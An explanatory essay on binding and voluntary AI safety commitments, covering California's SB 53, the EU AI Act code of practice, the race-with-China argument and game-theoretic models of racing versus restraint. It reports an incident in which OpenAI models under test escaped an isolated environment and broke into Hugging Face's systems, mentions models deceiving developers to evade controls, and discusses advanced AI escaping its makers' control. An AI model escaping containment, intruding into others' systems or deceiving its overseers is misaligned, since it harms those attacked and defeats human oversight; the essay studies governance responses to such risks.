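# Binding and voluntary commitments on AI development: why governments hesitate to restrict their own firms

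## What makes a commitment on AI binding

A government worried about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) can ask the companies that build it for promises or impose legal duties on them. The US federal government has mostly asked for promises. It obtained public safety commitments from leading AI companies in 2023 and again in September 2026, when six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" has been the US executive branch's term for AI in general since that month). The Trump administration has rejected repeated calls for sweeping federal legislation, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). One reason it gives is the need to win a race with China, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*.

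The companies at issue are the few frontier developers, which train the most capable general AI models. They include OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its rivals Anthropic and Google. National governments can bind the developers on their territory. In the United States, individual states can too, and California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law for frontier developers. The European Union legislates for every company that offers a model in its 27 member countries, including American companies.

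### Training compute as a legal threshold

A law for frontier developers has to distinguish them from thousands of other software companies. Legislators mostly do this by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, sets the threshold at more than 10^26 operations. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would need about 116 days of uninterrupted work to reach it. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (further training by means of rewards), so a company cannot stay below the threshold by splitting the work into stages. A company becomes a frontier developer when it begins a run that it intends to take past the threshold. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500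 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties.

Legislators use compute as a proxy for what a model can do because a developer knows its computing budget before training starts, whereas nobody can measure the abilities of a model that does not exist yet. SB 53 gives California's Department of Technology criteria for a good threshold: a company should be able to tell in advance whether the law covers it, the test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify the answer.

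The drawback of a fixed number is that it can come to cover too many companies or too few. Illinois adopted the same two thresholds in 2026, and National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* notes that they may catch more companies as computing gets cheaper and models grow. The California Legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks that its law does not reach. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but the number stays at 10^26 until the legislature changes it.

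### Five questions

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) describes agreements between states along three dimensions: obligation (whether the parties are legally bound), precision (how clearly the text defines the required conduct) and delegation (how far third parties have authority to interpret and apply it). Each is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others. For example, the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere is legally binding and quite precise, but gives almost no authority to any outside body. By contrast, the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, is loosely worded, and strong courts decide what it means.

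For a company under a domestic government, the same scheme breaks down into five questions.

1. Who wrote the obligation: a legislature, a regulator, or the company?
2. How exact is it? "We will test our models for dangerous abilities" leaves more room than a list of tests with dates and pass marks.
3. Who can check whether the company keeps it?
4. What follows a breach: a fine, a court order, bad publicity, or nothing?
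5. Who can change it, and can the company leave?

Abbott and colleagues deliberately left enforcement by a coercive sovereign out of their definition because almost no international institution could meet that standard. Companies are subject to a sovereign, so the definition here includes a penalty. A binding rule is a duty set by law that a firm cannot withdraw from and that an authority can enforce with a penalty. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a firm chose to make and can change or drop without breaking a law made for that promise. Whether a commitment is binding therefore depends on whether the firm can withdraw and whether an authority can penalize it. Who wrote the commitment, how exact it is and who can check compliance affect how much it is worth in practice, and a commitment can do well on one of these and badly on another. The White House Accord does well on checking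 because it provides for an independent external auditor, but it sets almost no consequences for a breach. Baker Botts found no formal enforcement mechanism, and President Trump called the pact "morally binding".

The last words of the definition, "a law made for that promise", are there because of a complication in American law.

### A promise that consumer law can enforce

Suppose a company announces that outside experts test each of its models before release, though no statute requires it to say so. If it then releases a model that no outsider has tested, the claim is false, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can bring a case under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids deceptive business conduct. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* describes the legal test as whether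 a material statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer.

The law firm Kelley Drye applied this reasoning to the 2023 White House commitments in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary*, published within days of their announcement. It cited a close precedent in the FTC's numerous cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two programmes for moving Europeans' personal data to the United States. Joining those programmes was voluntary, but falsely claiming to comply was still illegal. The FTC judges a statement by the overall impression it leaves on an ordinary consumer, so cautious drafting is only a partial defence. State attorneys general have nearly identical powers.

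How much enforcement this yields is uncertain. Kelley Drye conceded that the 2023 pledges used words like "developing" and "prioritizing", which make them hard to breach, and that most of the FTC's privacy cases ended in settlements, so judges have ruled on the theory less often than the number of cases suggests. Deception law also protects people who rely on a claim about a product, and it is not obvious that consumers rely on how a developer guards a model it has never released. The law applies only when a company's conduct departs from its words, so a company that openly withdraws a promise before changing its behaviour has much less to fear, as does one that never promised anything specific. A government that relied on this route alone would give its firms a reason to promise less.

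Several cases now apply the theory. They followed a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models under test escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. In October the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, the agency asked for records of security incidents and safeguards and for marketing materials, which regulators have to compare in a deception case. Eight states sued OpenAI the same month. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* reported that they want civil penalties and court orders against misleading claims about ChatGPT's safety.

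California's suit of 16 November reaches furthest into how a developer builds and tests its models. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents were escaping while it assured the public of strict controls and constant oversight, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, an old doctrine against conduct that endangers the community, whether or not anyone broke a promise. He wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI answers that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. A court could still reject the whole approach.

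### A voluntary code for a binding duty

The EU also arrived at a mixture of binding and voluntary commitments, but it started with law. Its 2024 AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. Article 53 requires all of them to document their models and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Article 55 adds risk management for the small group whose models are advanced enough to carry what the Act calls systemic risk. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though providers have two more years to comply for models already on the market, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The duties are fully binding because a provider that sells in the EU cannot opt out.

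The code of practice details how a provider can meet the Act's requirements, which the Act itself leaves open. Independent experts drafted the code with input from nearly 1,000 participants, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, published it in July 2025. Companies can choose whether to sign the code, which the Commission has since confirmed is an adequate way to show compliance.

Signing changes how a company proves that it obeys the law. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they follow the code. A company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it meets the same duties, for instance by analyzing the gaps between its own measures and the code's. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models. A signatory may leave at any time, and changes to the code don't bind it without its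 agreement, because the Commission invites signatories to sign each updated version.

By the definition above, signing the code is a voluntary commitment, while Articles 53 and 55 are binding rules. A company that leaves the code loses a convenient way to prove compliance but keeps all its legal duties. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral AI. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must prove its compliance on transparency and copyright in some other way. Meta is not on the list, but the Act still applies to it.

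The code is less binding at first than its text suggests. The Commission has said it will treat signatories that have not yet carried out every measure as acting in good faith, and will not necessarily count the delay as a breach.

### A law that holds a company to its own text

Under SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, a company writes much of its own obligation. The California Legislature found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that some of the reporting was too inconsistent and thin to protect the public. It made this practice a legal duty that works in four steps.

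A large frontier developer must write and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the level of ability at which a model counts as dangerous, the safeguards that then apply, the protection of the model's files against theft, and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer must then follow the framework. If it does not, only the state's Attorney General can sue, for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

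Other provisions bind regardless of what the framework contains. Frontier developers must publish a report with each new model and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They may not retaliate against employees who report dangers or make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban on false statements closes the gap in consumer law, because the state does not have to show that a statement would have misled a consumer.

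The weak points of SB 53 are that developers write their own frameworks and can change them. The law prescribes the subjects a framework must cover but leaves its level of ambition to the developer, so a company with a modest framework has modest duties. The developer can also rewrite the framework without anyone's approval, though it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days of a material change. It can therefore lawfully loosen a safeguard it finds inconvenient, provided that it does so in public and before it breaks the old text. The $1 million penalty is also small, at 0.2% of the lowest revenue at which a company counts as large. The law does make it illegal to depart from a framework silently, so a developer that wants to weaken its commitments has to face the embarrassment of doing so openly. Whether that is enough to deter it depends on who is paying attention.

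### Binding, strict, and pausing

A rule on AI is binding if the law imposes it and an authority can punish a breach. It is strict if it demands a lot. A pause is a specific demand that a company stop training or releasing models for a time or until it meets some condition. Political argument about AI rules often treats the three as one thing. Abbott and colleagues made the same distinction between legal form and stringency, observing that a declaration without legal force can have exactly the same content as a treaty.

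A precise rule is also not necessarily a strict one. Abbott and colleagues give the example of drivers who normally travel at 50 miles per hour. A speed limit of 55 would not slow them down, but a vague instruction to drive slowly may bring them down to 40.

The reporting duty in SB 53 shows how light a binding rule can be. A developer has 15 days to submit a short description of an incident and can continue training in the meantime. Even the report that accompanies a new model can be published on the day of release, so the law imposes no waiting period and barely slows the firms it binds. It also defines incidents narrowly. If a model escapes its developer's control but injures nobody and does limited damage, the developer must report the escape only if the model deceived it to get around its controls, the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and it materially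 raised the risk of catastrophe.

Voluntary commitments are stricter than the law on some points. Signatories of the White House Accord agreed to have an independent external auditor assess their controls, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). California's SB 53 does not require an audit. Large developers must describe their approach to outside assessment, and SB 53 dropped the audit provisions of an earlier California bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

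A voluntary pause can be the most expensive commitment a developer makes, because it forgoes sales while its rivals, who aren't bound by its decision, keep working. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reported that at the end of September 2026 OpenAI delayed the launch of its newest model over safety concerns. SB 53 can give such a pause some legal force. If a large developer's framework commits it to hold back a model that crosses a danger threshold, releasing the model would be a violation unless the company first amended the framework.

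## The argument against restricting domestic firms first

American officials often defend their preference for promises over laws by arguing that a law that slows American companies helps Chinese ones. The full argument has five premises.

1. Being ahead in AI matters greatly to a country's security and prosperity.
2. A lead, meaning the time by which one country's best models are ahead of another's, lasts long enough to be of use.
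3. Binding rules slow the firms they bind.
4. Rivals will not accept similar rules.
5. The harm of falling behind exceeds the harm that the rules would prevent.

The conclusion is that a state should not bind its own firms first.

Someone who thinks advanced AI is very dangerous can accept all of this, and the argument is strongest when such a person makes it. Suppose American developers are a year ahead, and Congress makes them wait for a regulator's approval before each large training run. Chinese developers have no such duty and catch up in the meantime. Companies outside Washington's authority then build the dangerous systems anyway, a little later. The law has made American companies more careful without making the world much safer, and the United States has lost whatever influence came with being ahead.

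The law professor Abiri (2025) quotes an early example of this argument in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. Testifying to Congress in 2023, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned of "extraordinarily grave threats" to US national security from AI within two to three years, but also argued that pausing American development would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values".

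### Who has made the argument

Politicians seldom state all five premises. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance relied on AI's value to a country's power and the harm rules can do to the industry. Abiri quotes his warning that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry" and his claim that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armed forces, intelligence services and surveillance. Senator Ted Cruz made the link to China explicit when he announced a Senate hearing called "Winning the AI Race" in May 2025. He said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". At the hearing, the Democratic senator Maria Cantwell also spoke of winning against China, so the premise that leadership matters had support in both parties.

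The companies made similar points in March 2025, when the White House invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan. OpenAI described "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", said that state laws could weaken the country's competitiveness and security, and proposed a voluntary partnership between the federal government and industry. Google asked for federal law to override (preempt) state laws that affect frontier models, and said that the right policy would ensure that "America's lead endures". Anthropic is a less clear case. It endorsed American dominance and wanted the government to clear regulatory barriers to deployment, but it was worried about energy supply and also wanted federal agencies to be able to assess any powerful AI system quickly.

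President Trump made a milder version of this argument in November 2026, in an interview three days after his party lost both houses of Congress in the midterm elections, according to CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026). The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* quotes him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", but he had reservations about rules that would let China pull ahead and leave Americans in "a deep second position". He added that "China has no guardrails", according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. Arab 48's *ترامب يقلل من مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي ويضع التفوق على الصين في المقدمة* (2026) reported that he put China about a year behind and said it would keep developing AI in any case.

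Trump also said in the interview that the risks of AI were manageable. His reason for opposing a slowdown of American developers was therefore nearly the opposite of Amodei's in 2023. If the danger is small, strict rules have little harm to prevent. Even if it is large, strict rules on American firms would prevent little of the harm, because it would come from somewhere else. Evidence that AI is dangerous weakens the first argument but not the second.

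Another worry is that China might promise restraint, break the promise, and use the time to overtake the United States. In *With AI, what's more important for the U.S. — winning or safety?*, a conversation on the US broadcaster NPR, Kelly and Feng (2026) attribute this worry to Trump and his advisers. On this view, even a signed agreement would not make it safe to bind American firms unless Washington could check whether China was keeping it.

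### How the argument appeared in the Senate

Congress was hearing this kind of reasoning well before 2025. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She sorted the witnesses by the interest they represented, then coded the testimony in passages of one to six lines. She grouped these passages into themes, looking for assumptions about AI that witnesses and senators shared.

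She identified three beliefs: that AI would bring enormous benefits, that its development was inevitable, and that American companies are building technology that promotes the country's values and interests. She calls the third AI nationalism. William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, asked senators to weigh national security and the risk of abuse against "preserving the U.S. lead". Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, compared AI to a gold rush and said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen".

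On Leach's reading, industry witnesses supplied these assumptions and senators adopted them, which narrowed the range of laws that either group would consider. Her evidence is better for what the witnesses said than for its effect on senators. She quotes representative passages but doesn't count how often each theme occurs, so the study shows that this reasoning occurred, but not how common it was or whether it determined any outcome. Senators may also have already held the same views. Industry representatives did make up most of the participants by one count in the paper, ten of sixteen, though Leach elsewhere gives the number of witnesses as 21.

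AI nationalism also includes concerns other than falling behind. Senator Chris Coons wanted AI to strengthen open societies against a Chinese version built to reinforce Communist Party values, a concern more about the content of AI than the speed of its development. Rijul Gupta, who runs the company Deep Media, warned against copying China's "state-driven approach" but also said that "something needs to be done". Neither remark is an argument against binding restrictions on American firms.

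Leach sees a contradiction when witnesses call AI unstoppable but also so fragile that regulation might stall it. The race argument can reconcile the two claims, because AI could be unstoppable worldwide while any one country's share of it depends heavily on that country's laws. A national rule would then move development elsewhere instead of preventing it. But the case against the rule depends entirely on how much development would move.

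### What the premises support

The strength of this argument depends on how much a rule slows the firms it binds. On Trump's figure of a one-year lead, a rule that delayed American developers once, by a month, would leave them eleven months ahead. If Chinese developers kept their present pace, they would catch up in ten years under a rule that permanently slowed American progress by a tenth, and in two years under one that halved it. These figures may exaggerate the loss, since Chinese developers who learn from American models would also slow down when there was less to learn from.

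Rules differ greatly in how much they slow AI development. The short incident reports that California's SB 53 requires barely slow it, whereas requiring a licence for every training run might delay it by months. Some people who make the argument accept this distinction. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Cruz's hearing that he wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", and Trump objected in November to rules that would put the country far behind. Neither statement is a reason to reject a binding rule that slows development only slightly, yet politicians often use the argument against binding rules in general.

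A rule only changes the odds of falling behind, but the fifth premise treats falling behind as certain when it compares that harm with the harm the rule would prevent. Suppose, for illustration, that losing the lead would be twice as bad as the accident the rule guards against, and that the rule raises the chance of losing the lead by one percentage point and lowers the chance of the accident by three. If the accident counts as a loss of 100, the rule adds an expected loss of 2 and removes an expected loss of 3, so it is worth having even though falling behind is the worse outcome. An opponent of the rule therefore has to show that it makes falling behind substantially more likely, which again depends on how much the rule slows domestic firms and how large their lead is.

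The claims about leads are also in tension. A durable lead would survive a modest delay, and it's hard to see how a country could rely for long on a lead that wouldn't. Defenders of the argument can resolve this by supposing that leads are fragile today, but that the first country to build a sufficiently capable system will gain an advantage nobody can reverse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how this might happen. AI systems that help to design their successors could set off an "intelligence explosion", in which abilities grow so fast that a small head start becomes overwhelming.

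The threshold rescues the argument by making a few months matter more, but it also gives safety rules more harm to prevent. Rendall and colleagues point out that a system powerful enough to give one state dominance might also escape that state's control, and that a race to build it would encourage developers to cut corners on safety. In *The Race to What?*, a newsletter essay criticizing Amodei, Bauschard (2026) similarly asks why the United States would still be in charge of an AI strong enough to make industry, energy and alliances irrelevant. Whether the months gained matter more than the harm prevented depends on how likely loss of control is, and the race argument contains no estimate of that.

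Finally, the argument applies only to restricting domestic firms first. A rule that slowed American and Chinese developers equally would leave the gap between them unchanged, so a government that accepted all five premises would still have reason to seek a joint rule, or to pass a domestic one that takes effect when others act. The premise that rivals will not accept similar rules is a forecast about negotiations, and a remark by Trump is some evidence against its most pessimistic version. He said in the CBS interview that whatever Xi Jinping decides gets done, according to Arab 48. If so, Xi could bind Chinese companies whenever he judged it to be in his interest.

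Amodei's position has moved in this direction. Financial Express reported that in September 2026 he led a call by technology executives to "pace the frontier". According to Bauschard, he still held that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world. Wanting everyone to slow down is compatible with believing that it is important to stay ahead.

### Abiri's reply: deregulation does not deliver security

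Abiri argues that removing safety rules does not make a country more secure. He criticizes a doctrine he calls the Regulation Sacrifice, which holds that each additional month of speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from near-term oversight. According to this doctrine, states should therefore put off regulating until they have an unassailable lead. Abiri doesn't dispute that national security should come first, or spend time on whether "race" is the right word.

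He finds that the doctrine rests on three assumptions: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that oversight causes delays long enough to matter, and that reaching the frontier first brings more security than hasty deployment takes away. These correspond to the premises above about the durability of leads, the burden of rules and the balance of harms. The doctrine needs all three, so refuting any one would defeat it.

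Abiri argues that AI spreads too quickly for any lead to last. Training gets cheaper, developers publish their models, researchers change employers and countries, and export controls on chips push Chinese companies to do more with less computing power. He cites a public ranking on which the margin between the best American and Chinese models fell from 9.3% to 1.7% in about a year. However, a small difference in score can still represent many months of work. Fast diffusion also supports his opponents' case in one respect, because a rival that catches up in months will take advantage of any pause.

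He argues that well-designed rules often speed companies up rather than delaying them, because they remove uncertainty about what the law will require. If that is true of a particular rule, the argument against binding firms first doesn't apply to it.

The third assumption matters most, as Abiri acknowledges. He grants that the sacrifice might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits, such as a breakthrough in defence, but he argues that it would not. In the near term, the main dangers are cyberattacks and disinformation produced at scale, and deregulation removes the disclosure and liability rules that limit them. In the medium term, AI could guide small groups through making biological weapons. In the long term, competition to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match people at most intellectual tasks, pushes developers to deploy systems they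 cannot control.

This part of his reply is strongest where a domestic rule protects the country regardless of what foreigners do. Screening synthetic DNA orders, one of his examples, can stop a would-be attacker whether the instructions came from an American or a Chinese model. The reply is weaker for safeguards inside American models. If dangerous abilities spread as fast as Abiri believes, an attacker whom an American model refuses may soon find a foreign model that will help, so the American safeguard may delay the attacker by some months. That delay may be valuable, but it is the same sort of temporary benefit that he dismisses when it comes from a lead.

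His thesis is also about dismantling oversight. Showing that a country is less safe with no rules doesn't show that it would be safer with a strict rule its rival has refused. To judge that, one would need to know how much the rule would slow development and how much danger it would remove.

### Whether talk of a race creates one

The argument so far depends on treating the rival's behaviour as a fixed fact to which a government responds. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh rejects this premise, claiming that talk of a race helps to create one. Abiri lists Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, among critiques of the race narrative.

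The claim fits what international relations scholars call a security dilemma, in which one state's measures to protect itself look threatening to another, which responds in kind. When American leaders announce that whoever wins the AI race will dominate, Chinese planners have a reason to hurry. Their haste then seems to confirm the American warning, and officials on each side who favour restraint lose influence. The premise that rivals will not accept similar rules would become true partly because people in power kept repeating it.

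Rendall and colleagues likewise cite a congressional advisory commission that in 2024 called for a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!". They think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and that the United States should avoid provoking it into doing so. In the NPR conversation, Emily Feng similarly said that Chinese planning documents show a clear wish to develop AI and put it to use quickly, but that it is arguably not in China's interest to build a model that could destroy humanity.

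It is hard to tell how much of the rivalry comes from rhetoric. Abiri quotes China's ambassador to the United Nations, who in 2023 accused "a certain developed country" of seeking "technological hegemony". The ambassador was also complaining that other countries' technology was being obstructed, so milder language from Washington might not have reassured him. In October 2018, more than six years before Vance spoke in Paris, Xi told Communist Party leaders to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies. American speeches of 2025 and 2026 therefore cannot have started the competition, though they may have intensified it.

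The usual answer to Ó hÉigeartaigh is that a state cannot safely assume its rival will show restraint, because intentions change. A country that now focuses on applying AI could later use its computers to race for AGI. Rendall and colleagues themselves observe that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so a government might learn of the change late. Even Bauschard, who thinks the dangers of a Chinese lead have been asserted more than demonstrated, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues.

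That answer justifies caution about rules that would slow domestic developers substantially, but it doesn't justify treating a race as certain. Beijing faces the same uncertainty about Washington, and if each side assumes the worst, neither finds out whether the other would have accepted a limit. A government can propose a joint rule without trusting the other side, since it can let its own developers continue at full speed until both agree and there is some way to check compliance. It can also adopt a domestic rule that slows developers only slightly without knowing China's intentions, because the country would lose little even if China were racing.

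## When restraint pays: models of two competing states

The argument against placing binding restrictions on domestic firms before a rival does the same depends on how the rival would respond. Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It can show what even a government that cares only about its own country would have to believe for racing to be in its interest, though it can't predict what Washington or Beijing will do.

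### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust game

A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one player. A player's best reply is the choice with the highest payoff, given what the other player does. An outcome is stable when each player's choice is a best reply to the other's, so that neither gains by switching alone. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, and it can still be bad for both players.

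*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) models two states that each choose between racing and restraint. The payoffs below are for the state that chooses the row.

| | The rival restrains | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **The state restrains** | 10 | 0 |
| **The state races** | 2 | 1 |

(The source's printed table swaps the 2 and the 0 relative to the usual convention, but its text makes the intended order clear.) Each state does best by matching the other's choice, so both restraining and both racing are stable outcomes. This is a trust game, also called a stag hunt.

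If the payoff for racing alone rises from 2 to 12, racing becomes the best reply whatever the rival does. Both states then race and get 1 each, although joint restraint would have given them 10 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) attribute this view of AI competition to people who favour racing. They reject it because they think racing is not in a state's own interest.

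In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise of restraint gives little assurance, because each side gains by breaking it even if the other keeps it. In a trust game, each side wants to keep its promise if it is confident enough that the other will. With the payoffs in the table, restraint has the higher expected payoff if the chance that the rival restrains is above one in nine. If the payoff from joint restraint were only 3, that chance would have to be above one in two. Katzke and Futerman conclude that when a race is very dangerous, even imperfect verification (ways to check that the other side is complying) could be enough.

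### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that many later ones build on. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't work as intended, the result is a disaster, which is worth 0 to every team. A successful AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 minus "enmity" to the others, so at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

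When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and faces a 70% risk of disaster. If the enmity is 0.5, its safety level doubles to 0.6. The risk is therefore highest when the lead is small and the enmity is high.

Knowing more about the teams' capabilities can also raise the risk. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 1, the model's formulas give a 50% chance of disaster if no team knows any capability, including its own, and 67% if every team knows them all. With five teams, the figures are 80% and 83%. These numbers are far too high to be forecasts, and they follow from the assumption that a team gains speed in exact proportion to the safety it gives up. The model's lasting contribution is to show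 how this tradeoff can lead a team to cut corners because it fears losing, even if it doesn't want a disaster.

### What joint restraint is worth

Katzke and Futerman assume that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They argue that these assumptions, which motivate a race to superintelligence, also make the race dangerous for any state that enters it.

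A nuclear-armed rival that expects to lose its deterrent has a reason to attack the leader's data centres before the project is finished. The leader could avoid an attack if its rival expected to keep up, for example by stealing the research, but then the lead would be worth little. The AI might escape its makers' control, as Rendall and colleagues also warn. Such an advantage would require extremely fast progress, which is when control is hardest. Even if the AI stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their own country's institutions as over foreign armies.

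Whether these dangers create a trust game also depends on how much each state values joint restraint. For Katzke and Futerman, joint restraint means that neither state builds superintelligence and both survive, which is most of what the states in their model want. If a safe victory is worth 1, defeat and catastrophe are each worth 0, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, then a state that races while its rival has stopped altogether can expect 0.85. It prefers joint restraint only if it values its present position at more than 0.85. A state that wants only to survive would value it that highly, but one that wants to dominate might not.

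They also describe a case in which a cautious state would build superintelligence anyway. Suppose the United States puts its chance of losing control at 10%, but thinks that if it holds back there is a 20% chance that China will go ahead, with equally bad results. Building is then less dangerous than holding back. A state in a trust game can therefore have good reasons to race, which disappear only if its expectations about its rival change.

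### Putting a price on catastrophe

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint not yet peer reviewed, derives the payoffs from a few quantities instead of choosing them directly. Two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. For each state, the possible outcomes are a safe win, which is worth 1, a safe win by its rival, and a catastrophe for both. The result depends on five quantities.

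- The capability gap combines computing power, research progress and economic size. It sets the frontrunner's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. With no gap, each wins half the time.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much worse it is to come second than first. A safe loss is worth 1 − W.
- The cost of catastrophe, C, is the loss to each state from an uncontrolled AI, measured against the value of a safe win. It can exceed 1.
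- Technological uncertainty, σ, sets how easily luck can overturn an advantage.
- Safety, s, is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races, so a racer that wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. The loser's safety has no effect.

Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys. They report that median estimates of the risk of human extinction are often around 5%, that between 38% and 51% of more than 2,700 researchers gave very bad outcomes at least a 10% chance, and that an earlier survey put the risk of bad or extremely bad outcomes at 31%. None of these figures measures how much more dangerous a race is than careful development, which is the quantity used in the model, so the 15% is best read as a plausible assumption.

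A simpler version shows where the results come from. Its numbers are illustrative, not results from the paper. Let W be 1, so a safe loss is worth nothing. The rivals are equal, so each wins half the time if they make the same choice, but a racer beats a restrained rival 90% of the time. As in the paper, the risk depends on the winner's safety. Here it is 15% if a racer wins and zero if a restrained state wins. The table below gives the payoffs for the state that chooses the row.

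| | The rival restrains | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **The state restrains** | 0.5 | 0.1 − 0.135C |
| **The state races** | 0.765 − 0.135C | 0.425 − 0.15C |

A state that races alone wins 90% of the time, and 85% of those wins are safe, which adds 0.765 to its expected payoff. The other 15% are catastrophes, which subtract 0.135C. Against a restrained rival, racing is therefore better than restraint if 0.765 − 0.135C is more than 0.5, which means C is below about 2. The states are then in a prisoner's dilemma. Against a racing rival, restraint is better only if C is above about 21.7. Between 2 and 21.7, the states are in a trust game.

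The upper threshold is so high because restraint against a racer lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 15% to 13.5%. The racer nearly always wins, and the restrained state loses most of its own chance of winning. A government that is sure its rival will race can consider catastrophe ten times as important as victory and still do better by racing.

How confident a state must be in its rival's restraint also depends on C. When C is 3, restraint is the better choice if the rival is at least 67% likely to restrain itself. That threshold falls to 38% when C is 5 and to 14% when C is 10.

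### How a lead changes the result

The appendix to Roussel and colleagues' paper gives exact thresholds. Write q for the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and B for (1 − s)/σ, the boost that a state gets from racing against a state that pauses. A pause is the best reply to a pause when

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1,

and it is the best reply to a race when

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × q − 1.

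For equal rivals with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, a racer beats a pausing rival about 82% of the time, and the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. If σ rises to 0.2, racing gives a smaller boost, and the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. If σ stays at 0.1 and W falls to 0.7, the thresholds are about 0.8 and 5.9.

Combining the thresholds of the two states produces four possible situations, which Roussel and colleagues call worlds.

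- In Preemption, the only stable outcome is that both race.
- In Trust, both racing and both pausing are stable.
- In Safe Harmony, both find it rational to pause.
- In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.

Subversion can only arise when one state is well ahead. Suppose W is 1, σ is 0.1, and the frontrunner would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice. By the formulas, both race if C is below about 1.4, and both pause if C is above about 3.6. Between those values, the laggard races because it has little to lose. The frontrunner knows this but pauses anyway, because it still wins about 62% of the time and its wins are safe.

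In this model, a state with a large lead loses less by restraining itself. Politicians, however, cite the risk to the American lead as a reason not to bind domestic firms first. If the United States is clearly ahead, it has more reason than China to restrain itself, but less reason to expect China to follow. If the two states were equal, a C of 3 would put both in a trust game.

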